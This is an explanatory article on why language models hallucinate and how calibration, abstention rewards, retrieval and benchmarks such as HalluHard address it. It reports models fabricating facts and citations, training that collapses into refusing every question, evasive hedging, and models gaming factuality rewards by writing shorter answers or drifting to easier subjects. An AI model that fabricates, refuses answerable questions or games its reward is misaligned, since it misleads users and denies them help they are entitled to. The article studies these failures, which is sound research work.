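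A player who always chooses the first set on the list that fits all the examples so far can fail, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. Suppose the right set is the multiples of 4, but the even numbers come earlier on the list. Every example will be even, so no example can rule out the even numbers. The player will therefore stay with them and sometimes produce a wrong number such as 6.

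E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that for some simple lists, no player can be sure of ever identifying the right set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can nevertheless learn to produce valid strings from any list whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes their method, in which the player picks out some of the sets that fit the examples, arranges them so that each lies inside the one before, and produces strings from the smallest one it has reached. It would therefore prefer the multiples of 4 to the even numbers. Eventually the right set is always in this sequence, and every set after it is a subset of it, so the player's strings are all valid.

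The drawback is that a subset may leave out many valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss was necessary, and Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it is for a broad class of models. A model in this class that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

This result is less discouraging for nonfiction than it may sound. A reference work can be entirely accurate without containing every true statement, and readers are used to encyclopedias that have no article on Captain Dall. But a model meant to be a guide to everything can't cover everything this way without some errors. The player may also need any number of examples for the strategy to work if the list is infinite. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that for a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan could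 fix in advance how many would be enough.

Real developers also have an advantage over the player because they can tell a model when it is wrong. OpenAI's paper cites a 2018 study by Steve Hanneke and colleagues in which a program could send its output to a person to check whether it was valid. The program could learn to minimize errors from a reasonable amount of data, but it needed an impractical amount of computation.

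### Abstaining on unseen facts

Kalai and Vempala warned readers not to take their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's example of a table of answers that returns "I don't know" for any question it doesn't cover shows why. Suppose the table contains every birthday in the training text from the earlier example. It never gives a wrong date, but 20% of questions are about people who aren't in it. Real text would give a date for those questions, so the table differs from real text on 20% of questions, and δ is 0.2. Subtracting δ from the bound of 0.195 gives a negative number, so the theorem no longer requires any errors.

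This kind of miscalibration doesn't harm users. The table is badly calibrated only in the sense that it outputs "I don't know" more often than people write it. In the ordinary sense it is perfectly calibrated, because it gives its answers with full confidence and they are always right. Post-training can move a model in the same direction by training it to abstain. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning is often cited as an example, but Kalai and Vempala note that OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is different from the calibration in their theorem.

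However, giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. A model that invents more birthdays than real text contains is also miscalibrated. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) measured how much probability a model gives to statements that aren't in its training data, which they call innovation. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, all training statements are true, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. Das and Srivastava proved that a model that does innovate will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

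Das and Srivastava showed that if, for example, 5% of a model's output consists of unseen arbitrary statements, nearly all of that 5% will be false on average, however much text the model has learned from. More data can therefore help only if it leads the model to make fewer such statements. The 2023 theorem had left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucinations, because under its weakest assumptions its bound disappeared as the training data grew.

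A model's new statements needn't be false if they aren't arbitrary. For example, a model can correctly add two numbers that nobody has added in print before. These theorems assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is clearly false for sums. Many real facts are less predictable than sums but not completely arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch every day. A model could predict their next lunch fairly well without having read about it.

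For truly arbitrary facts, the proofs assume that a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones among those it hasn't seen, but they allow it to recognize which statements it has seen. A table can do this perfectly by checking for an entry. This is harder for a neural network, which relies on its weights, but even the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained were less confident about people missing from their training data.

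## Whether models know what they do not know and can be trained to say so

A language model can't check whether it has an entry for a person, as a program could with OpenAI's table of birthdays. It can abstain at the right moments only if its internal state differs between questions it can and can't answer, and if training has taught it to act on that difference. Researchers have found several such differences since 2022, but getting models to act on them has been harder.

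### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran the experiments that most later work builds on. They used Anthropic's base models, with between 800 million and 52 billion weights, and began with multiple-choice questions, measuring a model's confidence as the probability it gives to each letter. The larger models were well calibrated on these questions, but the test only requires comparing a few options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose it too rarely. Giving the model 20 worked examples didn't help.

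They then had the models answer questions freely and judge their own answers. A new prompt repeated the question with the model's proposed answer, and the model had to choose between "True" and "False". The researchers called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and not much use. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers overall.

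Showing the model several of its own attempts also helped. For example, when asked for the third president of the United States, it might see Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and then judge whether "James Monroe" was correct. This considerably improved its judgments of short answers but helped less with long ones, such as computer programs. Answers from smaller models were also easier for models of every size to judge. This is a problem for self-checking, because a model rates its own mistakes as the most plausible.

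To decide when to abstain, a model would ideally predict whether it will be right before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to do this from the question alone. For each trivia question, they collected 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". When they compared a random new trivia question the model could usually answer with one it usually couldn't, P(IK) was higher for the first about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

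P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but the effect was small, so much of P(IK) probably reflects general difficulty. But the score also rose when the researchers added a document that answered the question to the prompt.

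In the same paper, post-training made an assistant version of the model look badly overconfident, but the researchers could largely repair this by raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, to 2.5. This would change probabilities of 99% and 1% for two options to about 86% and 14%. The same setting worked on three different tests, which suggests that the post-trained model still ranked its answers sensibly and had mostly exaggerated the gaps between them. The researchers warned that heavier training with rewards might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

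### Measuring disagreement in meaning

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests another signal of whether a model knows an answer. A model that knows a date should give the same one each time, while a model that is making it up will tend to vary. But a model can also vary its wording without changing its answer. A program that compared strings of tokens would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The French capital, Paris" as three different answers.

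Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues solved this problem with semantic entropy, which they described in *Nature* in 2024 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their program asks the model the same question several times, typically ten, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs. If each of two answers implies the other, given the question, the program puts them in the same group. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups:

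semantic entropy = − Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

In the simplest version, P(group) is the share of answers in that group. Suppose a model answers ten times that Harry Shearer was born in Los Angeles, in ten different wordings. All ten answers fall in one group, so the semantic entropy is zero, although the entropy of the wordings would be ln 10, or 2.3. If eight answers mean Los Angeles and two mean New York, the semantic entropy is 0.5. If the model names ten different cities, it is 2.3, and a program designed to be cautious would withhold the answer.

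Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, which included trivia, biology and arithmetic. The method gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 79% of the time, while P(True) and ordinary entropy did so about 70% of the time. It needs no examples of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't have to be retrained for a new subject. For longer texts, they split a biography into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether the model's fresh answers agreed with the claim.

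Semantic entropy can detect only errors that vary from one answer to the next. The researchers call these confabulations and deliberately exclude mistakes that a model has learned from its training text. If a model has learned that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it will give that answer every time, and the entropy will be zero. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to answer each question many times. Later in 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues found that a simple classifier could estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer, which avoids most of the extra computation.

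### Knowledge that stays inside

A model's internal state may be a better signal of what it knows than any of its answers. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure the difference in *Inside-Out* (2025). They paired right answers to a question with wrong ones, and defined how well a model knows the answer as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. If a scoring method puts every right answer above every wrong one, the model knows the fact perfectly by that method.

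This definition allows a fair comparison between scores anyone can observe and scores that require looking inside the model. The observable scores included the probability of the model writing an answer and its P(True). The internal score came from a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state as the model processed a question with a proposed answer. Across three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the internal scores indicated about 40% more knowledge on average than the observable ones. In some cases, the internal score ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

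Models can probably recognize a good deal that they don't put into words. The classifier was trained on labeled answers, so it could have supplied some of the knowledge itself, but it was very simple and would have been hard-pressed to store facts about questions it had never seen. This makes abstention easier to train, since training would only have to connect an existing signal to the output. Methods that sample many answers and keep the best are still limited, because they can't keep an answer that the model never writes.

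### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers broke the model's internal state down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognizable idea, such as a city or a sport. They followed how features strengthen or suppress one another on the way to an answer, then changed some of them to check that the answer changed as expected.

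Researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. Claude answered basketball for Jordan and declined to answer for Batkin. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever a user asked the assistant a question. For Jordan, features that respond to familiar people suppressed this group, so Claude answered. For Batkin, little suppressed it, so Claude declined. When the researchers artificially switched on the familiarity features for Batkin, Claude quite consistently claimed that he played chess.

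The circuit can also fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image recognition paper by Ilya Sutskever and two others. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model apparently didn't recall any of his papers, so it gave a plausible one. When asked about a less famous researcher who had also written papers, it declined to answer.

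This account predicts that a model is most likely to invent facts confidently about people whose names it recognizes but whose details it never learned. The risk should also be high for obscure questions about famous people, because recognizing a name is only a rough guide to knowing a particular fact about the person. A well-trained assistant should be fairly unlikely to invent facts about somebody as obscure as Captain Dall, because nothing about the name is familiar. It should also do well on Einstein, since it knows most of what people ask about him.

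*Do I Know This Entity?*, a separate 2024 study by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, supports part of this account. It found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models, some responding to basketball players, films, songs and cities the models knew, and others to ones they didn't. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the assistant refuse questions about real players, and strengthening the "known" one made it invent details about fictional players. The researchers had found these features using the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the assistant. So the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training apparently taught the assistant to use that distinction.

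Both studies examined short questions about named things. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other kinds of questions may well depend on other mechanisms.

### What a guess is worth

Even if models have these signals, they often answer anyway. OpenAI blames this on grading under which a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

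OpenAI's alternative is to put the required confidence, t, into the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. It gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (OpenAI's paper mistakenly prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, by answering. At 70% it can expect to lose 0.2 points, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

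Applying these penalties to the SimpleQA results of OpenAI's own models gives the following scores for every 100 questions.

| Required confidence | Penalty | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The older model scores higher than the newer one under ordinary grading but much lower at all the other thresholds. At those thresholds, even the newer model would have scored higher by never answering. These scores are a little unfair to both models, because neither was told about a penalty, and a model that knew of one might have abstained more often.

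If a test penalizes errors without stating the size of the penalty, a developer has to choose between a model that answers more often and one that abstains more often, and each will score better on some tests. If the instructions state a confidence threshold, one model can do best on all the tests by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. OpenAI calls this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can test for it without having the model state a percentage, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking whether errors fall as the threshold rises.

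OpenAI's argument for such instructions shows what would be rational for a model that could accurately estimate its chance of being right, but it doesn't establish that training on the new scores will produce such a model.

### Rewards for abstaining

The most direct test is to train a model with these rewards. Earlier methods used fixed sets of examples. According to *TIAR* (2026), developers collected several answers to each question and trained the model to prefer "I don't know" where appropriate. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answers the model gives during training and adjusts its weights, so the training can adapt as the model's knowledge changes.

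*TruthRL* (2025) compared a binary reward with a ternary one. The binary reward gave a right answer a positive score and gave both a wrong answer and an abstention −1. The ternary reward differed only in giving an abstention 0. It corresponds to OpenAI's penalty at a threshold of 50%, except that the penalty was not stated in the prompt.

The training method, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the average for that group. The comparison, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely:

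advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model tries a question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. Under the binary reward, all eight responses get −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the ternary reward, the average is −0.75, which gives the abstentions an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. Training will therefore increase abstention on questions like this. If the model instead mixes right answers with abstentions, the right answers get the higher advantage and training discourages abstention. In TruthRL's experiments, abstention rose for one set of questions and fell for another.

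*TruthRL*'s abstract reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning on four sets of questions. *TIAR* cites the same work but gives the reduction as 19.1%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

*KARL* (2026) found that a fixed reward can also go wrong early in training. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the abstentions would get the same +1.73 if their reward were −0.99 instead of 0, or any other value above the reward for a wrong answer. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by slightly lowering the reward for abstaining. A model that is still bad at the task produces many such groups, and each one pushes it toward abstaining. Abstentions still score above average in a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions.

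Eventually the model may abstain on everything. All its answers to a question then get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and training stops, even on questions the model could have learned to answer. KARL calls this collapse irreversible. KARL and TIAR both try to prevent it by making the reward depend on the model's apparent knowledge or on how difficult the question is for it, instead of keeping the reward values fixed. TIAR's method also doesn't require anyone to specify in advance how bad an error is. That makes training easier, but somebody still has to decide how cautious the finished model should be, because a wrong answer about a prescription can do more harm than one in a pub quiz.

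### Rewards for stated confidence

A model that can only answer or abstain hides a lot of information. Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT trained models to give an answer together with a percentage, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper that named the method RLCR. Their reward for an answer with stated confidence q is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts of rain. Someone who says 90% and is right loses only 0.01, but someone who says 90% and is wrong loses 0.81.

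It isn't obvious that a model should respond to this honestly. It might, for example, prefer a bad answer that it can be sure is bad. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model's expected reward is highest when the confidence it states, q, equals the probability p that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.36 by saying so and 0.27 by claiming 90%. Some other rules for grading forecasts can favor wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, a model with a 50% chance of being right could expect −0.19 from an honest attempt, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues proved that penalties with a suitable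 upper limit, such as the Brier score, avoid this problem.

Researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one document. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's confidence and accuracy differed by about 37 percentage points on average. RLCR, which uses a new reward, reduced the gap to about 3 points, and the model answered almost as many questions correctly. RLCR also improved calibration on other kinds of question, though by less, whereas ordinary training made it worse.

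Giving a confidence level with each answer lets users decide whether to use the answer. A historian looking for leads might want one with a 40% chance of being right, while an editor checking a caption would not. But confidence levels are only useful if people read and understand them, and a page with a percentage after every clause would be unpleasant to read.

### Accuracy in longer texts

Most requests for nonfiction need more than one short answer. If someone asks for a biography, the model usually knows some of the details, so "I don't know" is rarely the right response. The model should state the details it knows and leave out the rest. A reward for training this behavior has to score each claim separately.

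*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, a 2023 paper by Katherine Tian and colleagues, showed that such training can work. The researchers had a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights write several versions of the same text, then split each version into claims. In one variant of the method, a program scored the claims by checking them against Wikipedia. In another, it used no outside source and scored each claim by how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked about it. The researchers then trained the model to prefer versions with higher scores. The trained model's rate of factual errors was 58% lower than that of Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 in biographies, and 40% lower in answers to medical questions.

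A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are true can score well by saying little. A biography with two safe claims gets a perfect score, and one with 28 true claims out of 30 gets 93%, although most readers would prefer the second. Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta found that models trained on this reward alone learned to write shorter answers or drift to easier subjects. In their 2025 paper, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, they therefore added rewards for detail and for answering the question. Across six benchmarks, the share of false or unsupported claims fell by an average of 23 percentage points, while answers became 23% more detailed on average and no less helpful overall.

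These methods depend on a way to check the model's claims. If the reward comes from Wikipedia, training penalizes true claims that Wikipedia doesn't contain and teaches the model to avoid them. A reward based on the model's own consistency will strengthen any error that the model makes every time.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

The training methods above come mostly from published experiments on small open models. Companies have revealed much less about how they train the assistants people use. One of the fuller accounts is Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Meta took passages from the training text, had the model write questions about them and answer each question several times, then checked the answers against the passage. If the model kept giving informative but wrong answers, Meta generated refusals for it to learn from. Meta aimed to teach the model to answer what it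 knew and decline the rest, not to give it new facts.

Google has disclosed little of this kind about its latest models. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 without a technical report, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Google Research's *A New Era of Innovation* (May 2026) says the company's factuality research helped improve Gemini, and lists published work on benchmarks and on expressing uncertainty. It doesn't explain which of these methods Google uses in training or how Google rewards abstention.

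Google has been more open about what it builds around its models. In *Meet the researcher fighting AI hallucinations at Google Cloud*, Morange (2026) interviewed the Google scientist Cyrus Rashtchian, whose team prompts a model to do a task and then prompts it again to check its work. If the retrieved documents aren't enough for a definite answer, the system keeps searching. These external checks may well reduce errors, but they don't change the model's weights.

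The behavior of released models gives some indirect evidence. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time and abstained the rest. Its predecessor had the same rate, although it knew less. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, found that Anthropic's models did well mainly because they gave few wrong answers, while those from OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because they gave many right ones. Differences this large between companies with comparable technology suggest that training choices matter a great deal. Carbon hallucinated more than Argon, the Gemini 4 model that Google had announced a month earlier, so a stronger model doesn't automatically abstain better.

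### Reluctant users and evasive models

A company might have good commercial reasons not to train its models to abstain. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) that users would quickly leave an assistant that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Some evidence suggests that people dislike expressions of doubt. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the human ratings developers use in post-training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

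Xing's argument is persuasive for casual use, where a wrong answer does little harm, but less so for a law firm that has already had to apologize for invented citations. The 30% is also not fixed, since a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can often look the answer up. A model can also be accurate in many ways besides refusing. OpenAI mentions hedging, leaving out details and asking the user a question, and contrasts a bluff such as "September 30" with the safer "Sometime in autumn".

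A model can also become evasive and decline questions it could have answered correctly. This makes it less useful, and hallucination rates alone don't show it. OpenAI's scoring discourages evasiveness to some extent, because a model that always abstains gets no points, and any model that answers the questions it is sure of will do better. Hedging is harder to prevent. If an assistant writes "probably" in every sentence, none of its statements are quite false, and the word no longer helps a reader decide which of them to check.

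### Unfamiliar kinds of question

The most serious difficulty is that confidence learned on one kind of question may be wrong on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict its successes on trivia alone, then tested its predictions on other tasks. The table shows how often the model predicted a higher chance of success for a question it could answer than for one it couldn't.

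| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Last word of a passage | 61% | 85% |
| Short computer programs | 69% | 88% |
| Math word problems | 62% | 75% |

The model never trained on its successes at the word problems, so both figures in the last row are for an unfamiliar task. Predictions learned from trivia carried over fairly well to arithmetic but only slightly to the last-word task, where the model gave nearly every question a low score. Broader training helped on every task, but it also changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident on the word problems. Overconfidence is worse because it leads a model to state falsehoods rather than withhold some of what it knows, and a developer who saw only the better ranking could miss the change.

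Signals inside the model have a similar weakness. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported that classifiers trained to detect errors from a model's internal state often failed on a different set of questions. They concluded that models have several signals for truth that apply to different skills, rather than one universal signal.

Good average calibration can hide such failures. Suppose half of an assistant's questions are about famous people, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are about obscure people, where it is right 55% of the time. If it gives every answer 75% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but underconfident about famous people and overconfident about obscure ones. A genealogist who asks only about obscure people will find it wrong nearly twice as often as its stated confidence implies. Developers can correct this if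 they know which groups of questions to test separately, but they are least likely to know that for new uses, where they have no record of the model's errors.

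## Whether search and checking supply what the weights lack

If a model looks up a boxer's birth year and copies it from a good reference page, its answer will be right whether or not its weights store the year. Search works very well for short questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, which is close to the highest possible score because the test has an estimated error rate of about 3%. But they found far more errors in longer answers on specialized subjects, even from models that could search.

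### From a question to a cited answer

In a common form of retrieval, a program first cuts a collection of documents into passages of perhaps a hundred words. A small neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the network does the same to the question, and the program scores each passage by

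score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

where q is the embedding of the question and d is that of the passage. It puts the few passages with the highest scores into the model's context window along with the question, and the model can cite the ones it uses. Other systems match words instead, or send a query to an ordinary search engine.

In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues connected a program of this kind to the language model BART, gave the combined system 21 million passages from Wikipedia, and called the method retrieval-augmented generation. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, searched the web through a text-only browser and collected quotations to cite in its answers.

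Today's assistants usually work as agents, which search, read the results, reason about what is still missing and search again. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes a test of this skill, and its questions often require several facts in sequence. In one, the agent must add the birth years of three boxers: the British boxer who defeated Vazik Kazarian at the 1960 Olympics, the Moroccan who competed in the same light welterweight event, and a Dane who boxed at both the 1960 and 1964 Games. The agent has to identify each boxer and then find his birth year, which makes six steps. If each step has a 95% chance of success and the errors are independent, the agent will get the right total only about 74% of the time.

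Google DeepMind gave every model in this test the same search tool, so differences in score come from the models and not the search engine. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gain may have come from better recall, since the newer model also made 35% fewer errors on closed-book questions, but it probably used the tool better too.

### Five ways to get the boxers wrong

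The search may find nothing useful. The Moroccan boxer might appear in a table of results but have no biography online, in which case the agent should report that it couldn't find his birth year. Models often make up an answer instead. In a 2024 study, Hailey Joren, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues found that Google's open model Gemma answered about 10% of questions wrongly without any documents, but 66% when given documents that didn't contain enough information. The documents seem to have made the model more likely to attempt an answer.

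Clear instructions can make models fabricate much less often. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reports a small test from September 2026 by a marketplace where AI agents sell services to one another. The marketplace asked 16 models to extract details that were missing from web pages. The models made up a value 70.7% of the time, but only 20.2% of the time when the prompt told them to leave missing fields blank and not guess. GPT-5.6 Sol's made-up values fell from 30 to 6 across 36 pages. The marketplace ran each test only once, and a model that left every field blank would have got a perfect score, but the drop is too large to be chance.

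An agent can also find a page with the wrong birth year and copy the error. The programmer Willison (2025) discussed a case in which an assistant's wrong answers accurately summarized web pages that contained misinformation. The suggested remedy was to make the model look further, for example by asking for the evidence for and against a claim, or how the latest information affects the claim. This is good advice, but a user has to doubt the first answer before thinking to ask.

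A good page doesn't help if the model misreads it. A table of Olympic results lists winners and losers from several rounds, so a model could easily take the wrong name from it. The pages in the marketplace's test contained similar traps, such as an old price but no current one, or a fact-checker's name but no author.

Sometimes an answer looks well sourced but the citation doesn't support it. A page might confirm that the British boxer beat Kazarian but not mention when he was born. If a model cites that page after a sentence containing both facts, a reader will reasonably assume that the page covers both. Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four search assistants in 2023, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences the assistants wrote. About a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. Newer systems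 still have this problem.

Finally, what a model has stored in its weights can override a document. If the British boxer shares his name with someone famous, the model might give the famous man's birth year even with the right page in its context window. In 2024, Kevin Wu and colleagues studied such conflicts by giving six models documents with altered facts, including Olympic records. When a model could answer correctly without the document, it still adopted the document's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the model was confident in its original answer or the altered fact was very implausible. Keeping the original answer was correct in that experiment, but a model that behaves this way can also reject a correct document because it is confident in a false answer.

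### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to catch these errors in longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on computer code. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The model being tested is told to cite sources for its factual claims in every answer.

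The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of commercial research tools for lawyers. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers. Half of these papers had more than 1,000 citations, and half had 5 to 30. The language model based the medical questions on published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which advises the British health service. The researchers chose older papers and guidelines so that the models would probably have seen them in training.

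In the sample conversation about hallucination on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the user asks for a simple test and the model recommends SimpleQA. The model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but adds that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". This is wrong, because SimpleQA's criteria require answers that don't change over time, but it sounds plausible to anyone who hasn't read the paper.

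To catch errors like this, a judging program splits each answer into claims and searches up to five times for evidence on each one. It can open the full text of a source, including PDFs, to check whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For code, the program instead reads the whole answer and looks for packages or functions that don't exist.

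The researchers tested the judge against two postgraduates, who spent around ten hours on more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with them on 97% of the references and 87.9% of the judgments about whether a source supported a claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgments, so the judge was a little less dependable than a person on this small sample from one subject.

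Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode, were tested with and without search. The table shows the percentage of claims that were hallucinated or, for code, the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 from memory | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 from memory | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
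| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Code | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus and reduced it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The gains were largest in research and medicine, where both models had done very badly from memory. But search didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus with code. Many of the legal questions are bar exam problems about imaginary cases, so a search may find the relevant rule but not how it applies. These results are from February 2026, so they can't settle later disagreements about whether search helps Claude Fable 5.

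Search was much better at fixing references than at fixing what the models wrote about them. With search, the share of claims with a bad reference on the research questions fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model might therefore find the right paper, see only a summary, and make up the details. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more papers, which probably explains much of the difference between them. Opus may have read no more carefully than GPT-5.2 but chosen sources that were easier to read.

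The 30% hallucination rate for Opus with search is the share of claims that its sources don't support, not the share that are false. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, while a false statement that its source supports doesn't. The questions are also unusually hard. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented subjects, GPT-5 models had error rates of around 1% even without search. The scores without search come from models that had to cite papers from memory, which few people would ask for if they could turn search on.

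In the conversations on subjects that required citations, models hallucinated more in later answers and repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers. Zhang and Press found similar snowballing in shorter answers. In the code conversations, the hallucination rate fell, apparently because users moved from broad requests, such as building a program, to narrow ones, such as fixing a function.

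Longer reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 without search hallucinated 46.4% of its claims with reasoning off, 28.8% with a little reasoning, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

### Deciding what to look up

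Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the HalluHard researchers, has argued that models' performance without search still matters because they can't search for every statement they make. A commentator called Brand thinks only performance with search matters.

Searching costs little. HalluHard's judge spent about 11 cents on search queries for roughly 120 claims, or about a tenth of a cent per claim. Having a language model read the results costs more, and the process takes time, but a publisher could easily accept both for an encyclopedia article. In ordinary conversation, though, a model looks up some facts and writes others from memory. If it looks up 80% of its claims and gets 5% of those and 40% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate is 12%, and two-thirds of the errors are in the claims it didn't look up.

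Brand's measure is the right one for someone choosing an assistant, because it counts every error the assistant makes in normal use. But to reduce those errors, a developer needs to know which ones come from claims the model didn't look up.

An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that models may not search when they most need to. They asked models short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some made up. Without search, the models abstained more often on the made-up items and hallucinated more on the real ones. Fan and colleagues think that models have usually seen some trace of a real item, which makes them more likely to guess. This fits the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name suppressed the model's tendency to decline to answer. If familiarity also determines when an assistant searches, it will look up a boxer it has never encountered but may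 rely on memory for one it knows only slightly.

### Checking a finished draft

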